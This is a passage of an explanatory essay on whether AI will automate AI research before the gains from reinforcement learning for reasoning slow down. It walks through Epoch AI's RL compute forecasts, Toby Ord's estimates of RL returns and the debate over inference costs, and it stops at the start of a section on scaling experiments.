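# Will AI automate AI research before the gains from reinforcement learning slow down?

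## The two dates and why their order matters

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build them by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text and then refining it. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in these models has come from refining them with reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems correctly. In the same period, the models have become useful to the engineers and researchers who build them, and the leading AI companies now openly aim to automate a large part of AI research.

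Reinforcement learning for reasoning began with very little computing power, so companies could scale it up much faster than training as a whole. No company can keep up that pace indefinitely. Automated research might then become another source of progress, possibly one that builds on itself, since better AI systems would do more of the research that leads to better AI systems. Forecasters call the extreme version an intelligence explosion. Many of their forecasts depend on AI taking over research before the fast gains from reinforcement learning end.

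### Pretraining, reasoning RL and inference scaling

Training starts with pretraining. The developer has the network predict the next word, or word fragment, across a huge collection of text, and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The resulting model has broad knowledge. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that from 2020 to 2023 companies improved their models mainly by using more compute (the computing work that training takes) on this stage.

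Reasoning RL, short for reinforcement learning for reasoning, comes afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers. A program then checked them, comparing a final number with the known solution or running submitted code against test cases. A further reward covered only the layout of the answer. The training algorithm scored each answer against the others in its group:

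advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and answers are scored only on correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a steady supply of questions that the model can answer correctly some of the time.

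DeepSeek's reward did not depend on the reasoning steps, but as training went on the model wrote increasingly long chains of reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Inference scaling means letting a finished model compute for longer on each task. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, showed that accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring system ranked 1,000 attempts. The drawback is that a developer has to pay for inference every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

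The effects of the two methods are hard to separate, because reasoning RL made long computation worthwhile. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in a primer on reasoning models that earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to reason at length. Researchers disagree about how much each method contributes. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and attributed the gain about equally to the training and to the longer computation, but called its estimates highly uncertain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord looked at the same two versions and attributed most of the gain to the longer computation. Epoch AI measured the gain in equivalent pretraining compute and Ord in test scores, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

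Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning could grow very quickly at first because it used so little of the total training compute. OpenAI's second reasoning model, o3, came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much RL compute. If RL compute is a fraction f of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10f) ÷ (1 + f). When f is 1%, the total rises by about 9%. When RL already equals pretraining, the total grows 5.5 times. Ord uses both cases to explain why early increases in RL added little to total compute and why later ones must add much more.

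Nobody outside the companies knows f well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75% for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first experimental reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates about 20% for the finished R1. Either figure left room for RL to grow much faster than training as a whole, and the RL runway is the period in which it can do so.

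### What "flattening" can mean

People who expect the gains from reasoning RL to flatten may mean any of three things, which need not happen at the same time.

In one sense, the gains slow down once RL takes up so much of all training compute that it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses this sense. This slowdown is almost certain because RL compute cannot outgrow total compute forever, and only its date is unclear. It does not make a tenfold increase in RL compute any less useful, but each such increase takes longer.

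Another is diminishing returns, where each tenfold increase buys less than the last. The remaining sense is a ceiling, a level of performance that more compute does not lift. Khatri and colleagues give a formula that keeps these two apart. They describe the success rate R after an amount C of RL compute as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Plotted against compute on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, the curve has the shape of an S.

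In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint at 1 unit of compute and B equal to 1. Going from 0.1 units to 1 adds about 16 percentage points, and going from 1 to 10 adds about 16 more. Going from 10 to 100 adds about 3 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than half a point. Returns have fallen sharply by the third step, while the model is still short of its ceiling.

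Ord's argument doesn't quite fit this scheme. On the OpenAI charts he studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute brought a steady gain, which he takes to be the middle stretch of a larger S-curve. His concern is that another tenfold increase is a good use of compute while RL is 1% of the budget but a poor one when RL is half of it.

The formula holds for one model and one set of training data, and Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods level off at different heights. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the training data, the quality of the checking program and the model's architecture among the factors that can move the ceiling. A company that hits a ceiling may therefore get past it by changing its method. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers cannot reliably locate a ceiling unless they run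 the training long enough to reach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both a straight line and an S-curve as local approximations to the same learning process, so a good fit to part of a run does not establish what happens later. A score near 100% may also mean only that the test has too few hard questions.

Developers could run out of room to scale up compute quickly while returns are still good, in which case progress would slow for lack of compute. Returns could also level off while there is still plenty of room to scale. Epoch AI raises the possibility that this could happen if developers ran short of suitable problems. It also suggests that reasoning models might keep improving quickly after compute growth slows, if the early gains came more from better data and algorithms than from compute.

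### What it takes to do AI research

AI R&D is the research and engineering people do to improve AI systems. A typical project begins with an idea, perhaps a change to the way a model learns. Researchers write the code and run experiments, usually on a small scale. They then judge whether the result would hold in a much larger model and decide what to try next. A successful project often produces what Amodei calls a compute multiplier. With a 2× multiplier, a result that used to cost a company $10 million costs $5 million.

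How much AI research an AI system could take over depends on what the work mostly consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in a policy newsletter, describes it as optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, much of which comes down to software engineering. Reasoning RL is promising for this kind of work because it works best where a program can easily check the result. Epoch AI was more cautious in its primer, arguing that a significant fraction of AI research needs feedback from experiments, which pure reasoning ability does not supply. These positions are compatible if AI takes over the coding well before the rest.

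Research progress therefore has two main inputs. Research labour is the work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the stock of chips available for trying things out. Experiment compute is easy to overlook because published training costs usually cover only the final run. Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek's quoted figure of about $6 million was for training one model. The press reported that the company had chips worth around $1 billion, though he could not confirm this, and he noted that AI companies use their extra chips to develop ideas and to train models they have not yet released. AI systems can add research labour quickly by running in many copies, but they cannot add chips nearly as fast.

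The research speed-up is how many times faster AI R&D goes with AI help than without it. A speed-up of 2 means a year's worth of research in six months. The research speed-up can be much smaller than the speed-up on a single task. If a 100-day project is half coding and half waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2, unless the AI also found ways to learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments.

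The usual measure of how close AI systems are to doing such work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model takes. A 50% success rate is well short of what most employers would call reliable. The test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness for this reason.

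### Which comes first

Neither date has to be a single day. Hyperdimensional points out that the automation of AI research is unlikely to be one recognisable event, and most of it will happen out of public view. An AI system that takes over a company's coding would arrive before one that can do all of its research, perhaps by years. The gains from RL will also flatten unevenly, perhaps in one subject long before another. Mathematics has gained a great deal from reasoning RL, while Epoch AI found almost no improvement on a test of creative writing.

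The two dates also affect each other. The longer the fast gains last, the sooner AI systems are likely to be capable of research. AI systems that help with research could also extend those gains by producing new training problems or finding methods that need less compute.

How much automation speeds up progress depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each improvement in AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows, the feedback loop is strong and progress accelerates, even on a fixed stock of chips. If the difficulty grows faster, or if compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, the loop is weak and automation speeds up progress only temporarily. Either date can come first, and the loop can be strong or weak in each case, so there are four possible outcomes.

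- Automation comes first, with a strong feedback loop. AI systems take over research while reasoning RL is still delivering, and progress accelerates from there. Flattening then matters little, because the automated researchers can look for whatever comes after reasoning RL.
- Automation comes first, with a weak loop. Research goes faster, perhaps several times faster, but the acceleration does not sustain itself. Limits on compute and the end of the runway still matter.
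- Flattening comes first, with partial automation already in place. The fast gains end when AI systems do much of the coding and some of the experimental work, but people still direct the research. The question becomes whether that help is enough to make up for the lost gains and carry the field on to full automation.
- Flattening comes first, with little automation. Progress falls back on larger pretraining runs, inference scaling and human ideas, and full automation probably arrives much later, or waits for a new method.

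## Epoch AI's forecast that RL compute would catch up within about a year

RL compute can keep growing fast only until it reaches the scale of the largest training runs. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated how far below that scale it was and how quickly it was catching up. He concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which he estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

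### How far RL compute had to go

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The largest training runs in early 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as one of them.

Josh You's only figure for OpenAI's reasoning models came from an OpenAI chart, which showed that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. He inferred that the chart measured RL compute, because it showed an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart measured total training compute, including pretraining, a model with so little could hardly have scored that well.

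He started from an absolute figure for DeepSeek-R1, since it scored about as well as o1. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated R1's RL compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Erdil assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, at an average of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which makes about 2 trillion tokens. At roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, that is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $1 million.

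Two other developers had published enough to estimate their RL compute. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or about 10²³ FLOP, which was less than 1% of the model's pretraining compute. Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ FLOP on RL for Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had first learned from worked solutions by other reasoning models, so they are poor guides to how much RL compute o1 or o3 needed.

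The last piece of evidence was Amodei's remark in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. At DeepSeek's training costs, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Josh You took the remark to mean that nobody had yet reached that scale, though he noted that Amodei was presumably guessing about his competitors.

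### From the gap to a date

The step from 6 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ is a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Fourfold growth a year is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or 0.05 a month. If G is the starting gap in orders of magnitude and T the number of months in which RL compute grows tenfold, then

months until RL compute catches up = G ÷ (1/T − 0.05)

Josh You considered values of T from 3 to 5 months. If T is 4 months, a gap of 2.2 closes in 2.2 ÷ 0.20 = 11 months, which matches his forecast of "perhaps within a year".

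| Starting gap | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 orders of magnitude | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2.2 orders of magnitude | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Starting from May 2025, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude would close between January and August 2026, and a gap of three would close between April 2026 and January 2027. The top row covers the possibility that o1 used as much RL compute as Erdil estimated for R1. In that case o3, which used ten times as much as o1, was already closer to the frontier. Because growth was so fast, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date by only five months at the middle pace.

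The starting point turned out to be wrong. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a figure for its training expenses for the first time, as The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* reported. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1 itself. Together, these come to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure, assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, as Josh You did when he converted Nvidia's chip-hours. The main reason for the lower figure is that each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, far fewer than Erdil had assumed. He had called this number the biggest uncertainty in his calculation.

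Even 30% may be too high. During RL the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does, and Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes only 5% to 20% for RL. On that assumption, R1 used between 3 × 10²² and 1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the gap to the frontier was 3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude. At the middle pace, the gap would close in 15 to 18 months, in the second half of 2026.

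Once RL compute caught up, it could grow only fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months, up from about four before.

### Limits other than compute

Josh You named three things that could stall RL before compute ran out. One was a shortage of suitable problems, since RL needs a steady supply of ones that the model can solve only some of the time.

DeepSeek reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through its question set, which implies about 208,000 different questions. A run a thousand times larger on the same pattern would need about 200 million. Developers can reduce that number by training larger models, or by having the model write longer answers or more answers to each question, since these use more compute without requiring new questions.

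Good problems also take work to make. DeepSeek collected about 7,700 problems from two programming contest sites, but the sites do not publish their test cases. The company had an earlier model write programs to generate tests, then threw out tests that rejected known correct solutions and kept those that caught known wrong ones. It had very little RL data for ordinary software engineering, so R1 improved less there than in math. On the AIME math contest, R1 scored 79.8%, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's model without reasoning training. On a test of fixing faults in real software, R1 scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

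That contrast also bears on his next concern, that reasoning training might not carry over well to fuzzier fields outside mathematics and code. Developers seem to have responded by building checkable tasks in more fields. xAI described a "massive data collection effort" for Grok 4 that went well beyond mathematics and code. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) reports that much of the work since o1 and o3 has applied RL to new domains. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, says most of its work is now for RL. Scale AI has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with the other evidence. So far, the supply of problems seems to limit the speed of RL scaling rather than prevent it.

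The remaining concern was research overhead, since a developer may have to run many experiments to find out which problems and reward schemes work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the whole training of Grok 4 cost $490 million. Overhead on this scale could hold RL back. It also means that companies partly choose how large their biggest training runs are, since they could move chips from experiments to the final run, though they would learn less.

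However, he also says that better data or algorithms may have driven most of the gains so far, and o1, the first reasoning model, offers some support for this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over its likely predecessor to a new training method that did not need much more training compute.

### What developers have disclosed since

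In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described labs' RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing its RL compute close to its pretraining compute. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported the two as equal and called this a first for the industry. In its written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI says it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the compute used previously.

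If the chart is right, one leading developer, xAI, had reached parity two months after the forecast, far sooner than the 11 months in the central case. But xAI had also started closer to parity. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Grok 3's RL compute would then have been about a tenth of Grok 4's pretraining compute. That is one order of magnitude short of parity, while Josh You had assumed a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude.

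The chart is weak evidence for anything more exact. xAI's announcement gives no FLOP figure for either stage, and Epoch AI warns that the company's public statements are often vague. Equal compute could also mean equal chip time, which might give RL only half as many FLOP as pretraining, or fewer, because chips run less efficiently during RL. Even then, RL would be within a factor of two or three of pretraining, a gap of two or three months at the old pace.

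Once RL accounts for half of all training compute, its share can at most double, so RL compute has little room left to grow faster than the total. If xAI kept its pretraining compute fixed, its next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply its total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, slightly above Josh You's figure, so that increase would take about a year.

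Developers may also prefer to stop raising RL's share of compute earlier. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that RL should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should keep the largest share, and that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result necessarily holds for models thousands of times larger. If the best share for RL at the frontier were a quarter of total compute, RL compute would stop growing faster than the total about three months sooner than if RL could take nearly all of it.

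OpenAI seems to have taken a different route from xAI. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training (everything after pretraining, including reasoning RL) with a smaller base model. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods match what used to take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. A developer taking this route can quickly raise RL's share of compute while the whole training run stays far below the frontier in size, so it still has room to scale everything up. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and thought that growth at current rates could not last "for much more than a year". That puts the end of this rapid growth in late 2026 or soon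 after, some months later than Josh You's central case.

The clearest disclosures of 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL on top of an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it does not give RL's share separately. These figures show that a developer can use far more compute for post-training than was used for pretraining, but because Cursor started from other people's base models, they don't show how RL compares with the largest runs.

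There is little public data on those runs. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, a year after its release. That probably reflects limited disclosure more than a lack of larger runs since. Epoch AI also called the public data on RL scaling thin in February, and it had to estimate the figures for GPT-5 because OpenAI has not published how it split the model's training compute. Josh You's forecast of RL compute has therefore held up at the one frontier developer that gave a comparison, where parity came early. For OpenAI, the best outside estimate is that the runway ends around the end of 2026, but OpenAI had published nothing that could confirm this when the estimate was made.

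## Toby Ord's estimate of how little extra RL compute buys

When the runway ends, RL compute grows more slowly. How much that matters depends on how much further increases would have improved models. In October 2025, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that they would improve models very little. By his estimate, RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

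### Reading the slopes

The two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1 plot its AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against the compute spent on each answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications of compute, and each covers a factor of about 100. The points lie close to a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. On the inference graph, the score climbs from about 20% to 80% over two tenfold increases, so b is about 30. On the RL graph, it climbs from about 33% to 66%, also over two tenfold increases, so b is about 16, roughly half as much. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes four of them, or 10,000 times more compute. Halving b doubles the number of tenfold increases needed for a given gain, which squares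 the increase in compute. Ten times more RL compute is therefore worth about three times more inference compute.

These numbers are read from a chart, and small differences matter. If they are exactly 33% and 66%, the result is 3.6 steps instead of four, or a factor of about 4,300. A longer curve from the launch of o3 supports the figure of four steps. On that curve, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold steps for o1 and one more for o3, or 15.5 points a step.

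Ord also checked the ratio against the number of tokens models use. If ten times more RL helps as much as three times more inference, o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens to match it on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This would fit the ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed the figure. Each new model probably also had better data and methods, in which case RL compute alone contributed even less than the ratio implies.

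The inference slope has broader support than the RL slope. Ord found a similar climb for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. He notes that for other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or climb more slowly. For RL, he had training curves from one company on one competition, and Epoch AI says only that the chart's horizontal axis is "most likely" RL compute. Ord argues that other leading companies cannot be scaling RL much better, based on the indirect evidence that their models are about as good as OpenAI's.

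### From a mathematics score to a GPT generation

A gain on AIME says little about how much better a model has become overall. Ord therefore compared RL with the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He calls the result an educated guess, and it has three steps:

1. One GPT generation equals 100 times more pretraining, or two tenfold steps.
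2. Two earlier studies, one by Andy Jones and one by Epoch AI, estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training. That makes three tenfold steps.
3. RL needs twice as many steps as inference, which makes six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

The middle step is the weakest, because Jones studied board games and neither study looked at reasoning models like those in OpenAI's charts. The last step applies a ratio measured on school mathematics to ability in general. Because the steps are powers of ten, modest errors in them change the result greatly. If 100 times more inference matched 100 times more training, the same reasoning would give a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

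Ord illustrates the larger figure with the 200,000-chip data centre where xAI trained Grok 4. Training with a million times more compute would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of that size, and would use five years of the world's electricity production.

### Why the early gains were nearly free

Poor returns did not matter while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining a model and then repeatedly raises its RL spending tenfold. On Ord's reading of the charts, each tenfold increase improves the model about as much as tripling the tokens it uses on every answer.

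| RL spending | Extra cost of the step | Total training cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 1.09 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 1.8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 5.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 9.2 |

The first row is Ord's guess at OpenAI's position between o1 and o3. The third row starts with equal compute for RL and pre-training, which was xAI's position according to its chart for Grok 4. Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had already scaled up RL by a factor of about 1,000,000 while no more than doubling their total training cost. Scaling it up by another factor of 1,000,000 would multiply the total cost by nearly the same factor.

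Whether the third row is a bad purchase depends on how heavily customers use the model. Tripling the tokens per answer triples the cost of serving the model, and Ord says leading developers already spend more on serving models than on training them. In the example, the company would have spent $200 million on training by the time it reached parity, and the next RL step costs $900 million. If serving the model at its current token use would cost more than $450 million over its lifetime, tripling the tokens would add more than $900 million, making it more expensive than the RL step. A developer with many users could therefore still prefer RL somewhat beyond parity, but it would need to raise the money for training in advance, and each later step would cost ten times as much as the one before.

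Ord concluded that inference was the only kind of compute with much room left to scale. He thought pretraining scaling had already stalled, which is disputed. In his October version, he allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November revision, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10 or 100 times more RL compute.

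### Why the RL slope is shallow, and whether it has to be

At first Ord linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL answer. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob found a gap in this explanation. In the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the essay's earlier forum version, he pointed out that making RL less efficient by a constant factor lowers the line without changing its slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same result, the score would be a + b × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10,000), which is the original line lowered by 4b. RL's slope can be shallower only if its efficiency falls as training goes on.

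Ord agreed, and suggested that longer answers could be the cause. In DeepSeek's training, average answer length grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If compute per step grows the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope of score against log compute, because log(√compute) = ½ log(compute).

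That would explain why RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining. But Ord estimates that it needs three times as many to match the gain from one GPT generation, six compared with two. He acknowledged that his calculation rested on a couple of large assumptions.

If answer length is the cause, developers can limit how long answers become. They can also spend more on new training problems, which Jacob expected to become worthwhile once RL compute was no longer cheap. He thought RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, rather than three times as many, which makes a very large difference to the total compute needed. The table starts from parity and assumes that total training compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace.

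| RL steps per pretraining step | Extra RL compute for one GPT generation | Extra total compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 500 times | 4 years |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 5,000 times | 5 years |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 8 years |

Nobody expects fivefold growth to last eight years, so on Ord's figure RL alone could not produce another generation. On Jacob's more favourable figure, doing so would be slow and expensive but not absurd. The public evidence doesn't show which figure is right. Both figures hold the training method fixed, and a better method could produce gains without the extra compute.

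Another commenter objected to treating RL and inference as interchangeable, arguing that a model with little RL stops improving at some level of performance, however long it runs, and that more RL raises that level. He asked whether Grok 4 before RL, given 100 times more inference, could match the finished model. Ord's ratio seems to imply that it could, since Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times more RL.

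In reply, Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and that most of RL's benefit comes from this. His point was that the developer has to pay for the RL and then pay again for the longer reasoning whenever someone uses the model. He also said that the line in his conclusion about having lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he intended.

The ratio is therefore best used for small changes. A developer can use it to estimate roughly how many extra tokens would match one more step of RL, but not what a model could do with no RL at all. In a simple calculation in the same discussion, Ord found that the best plan scales inference by two tenfold steps for each step of RL. RL's own contribution, at a fixed number of tokens, is then about 20% of the gain. The commenter still expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much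 benefit as the last, because it would make even longer reasoning useful.

### Whether inference becomes too expensive

If most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning, further gains depend on whether users will pay for it. Ord noted that the cost rises with the number of users and how much each of them uses the model, so a company cannot recover it by selling more. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. By his estimate, a gain equal to one GPT generation through inference alone takes 1,000 times more compute per answer, which would raise that to about $1,000 a day. He thought $10 a day was near the limit for most people. After that, inference could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, which he put at about threefold a year. Some industrial users might pay 100 or 1,000 times more per query, most likely for coding, but he was sceptical.

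In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether this was already happening. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has found that their time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, grow exponentially. If cost grows at the same rate as task length, the cost of AI relative to a person stays the same. If cost grows faster, part of the measured progress comes from spending more. Ord found signs in METR's limited data that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising at the frontier.

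Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this debate often confuses doing larger tasks with putting more effort into tasks of the same size. Larger tasks use more compute, but a person also needs ten times as long for a job ten times as big. In his reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), he reserves the term inference scaling for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

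Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $1,000. The cost per job has risen tenfold, but Greenblatt would not count this as inference scaling because both models cost 5% of the human price. He would count it if the successor's job cost $500, which is 50% of the human price.

Greenblatt expects each model to have a range of tasks in which cost rises in proportion to task length. Beyond that range, extra computation helps less and less. Better models extend the range, so developers can keep moving to longer tasks at a small fraction of human cost. Ord's worry applies to a company that pushes one model far beyond its range, but not necessarily to progress from one model to the next.

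The available data are poor. Ord used METR's curves of cost against task length to estimate what an agent could achieve at each level of spending. Greenblatt objected that the curves only show how far an agent had got when testers cut it off early, and that an agent that knew it had a small budget might work differently and do better. Ord accepted the point (*All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*).

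In a follow-up, Redwood Research used METR's data to compare AI and human costs directly. It reached the opposite conclusion from Ord and argued that his method greatly overestimates hourly costs. It also argued that higher spending on inference can only bring forward the dates extrapolated from METR's trend, since developers still have room to spend more. Ord himself calls his evidence weak and noisy, so Redwood Research's argument is stronger for now, though it too depends on METR's small set of tests.

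In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts more of Ord's case. It agrees that inference costs rise, because harder tasks often need more steps and RL does not seem to help a model do more steps in computing each token. But it argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 next year and $500 to $2,000 the year after.

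Other estimates are lower. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold gain from hardware to get about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, in about five years, 1,000 times as much inference would cost no more than today's amount costs now. It would take about six years at Ord's threefold rate, and between three and a little over four years at Epoch AI's rates.

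These rates measure how quickly a capability gets cheaper after someone has reached it, and the newest capability may still be expensive. The rates also depend partly on RL. o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens, which lowered the cost of that level of performance, and ten times more RL probably helped. If RL scaling slows, costs may also fall more slowly.

An AI company can use an expensive model internally as long as it costs less than the staff time it saves, or brings results sooner. Ord's limit of $10 a day is the price consumers will accept, so it is little help in predicting when AI companies could automate their own research. It is more relevant to whether sales can keep funding larger training runs.

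Ord's later statements are more moderate than his essay. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he suggested that a sensible split of compute between pretraining, RL and inference might be 3:1:2. He expected compute scaling to be about half as important to AI progress as before, and did not rule out a new form of scaling. He saw room for RL to grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times more compute. He also said that all this lengthens timelines "somewhat". He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", slightly later than Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's runway would last until about the end of 2026.

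## Scaling experiments that look for a ceiling on RL

Ord had to estimate his slopes from charts that OpenAI published with its announcements. Other researchers have run their own reinforcement learning experiments, on models small enough to train many times, and recorded how scores changed with compute. Their results are evidence about whether the gains approach a ceiling and what would raise it.

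### Predicting the rest of a run from its start

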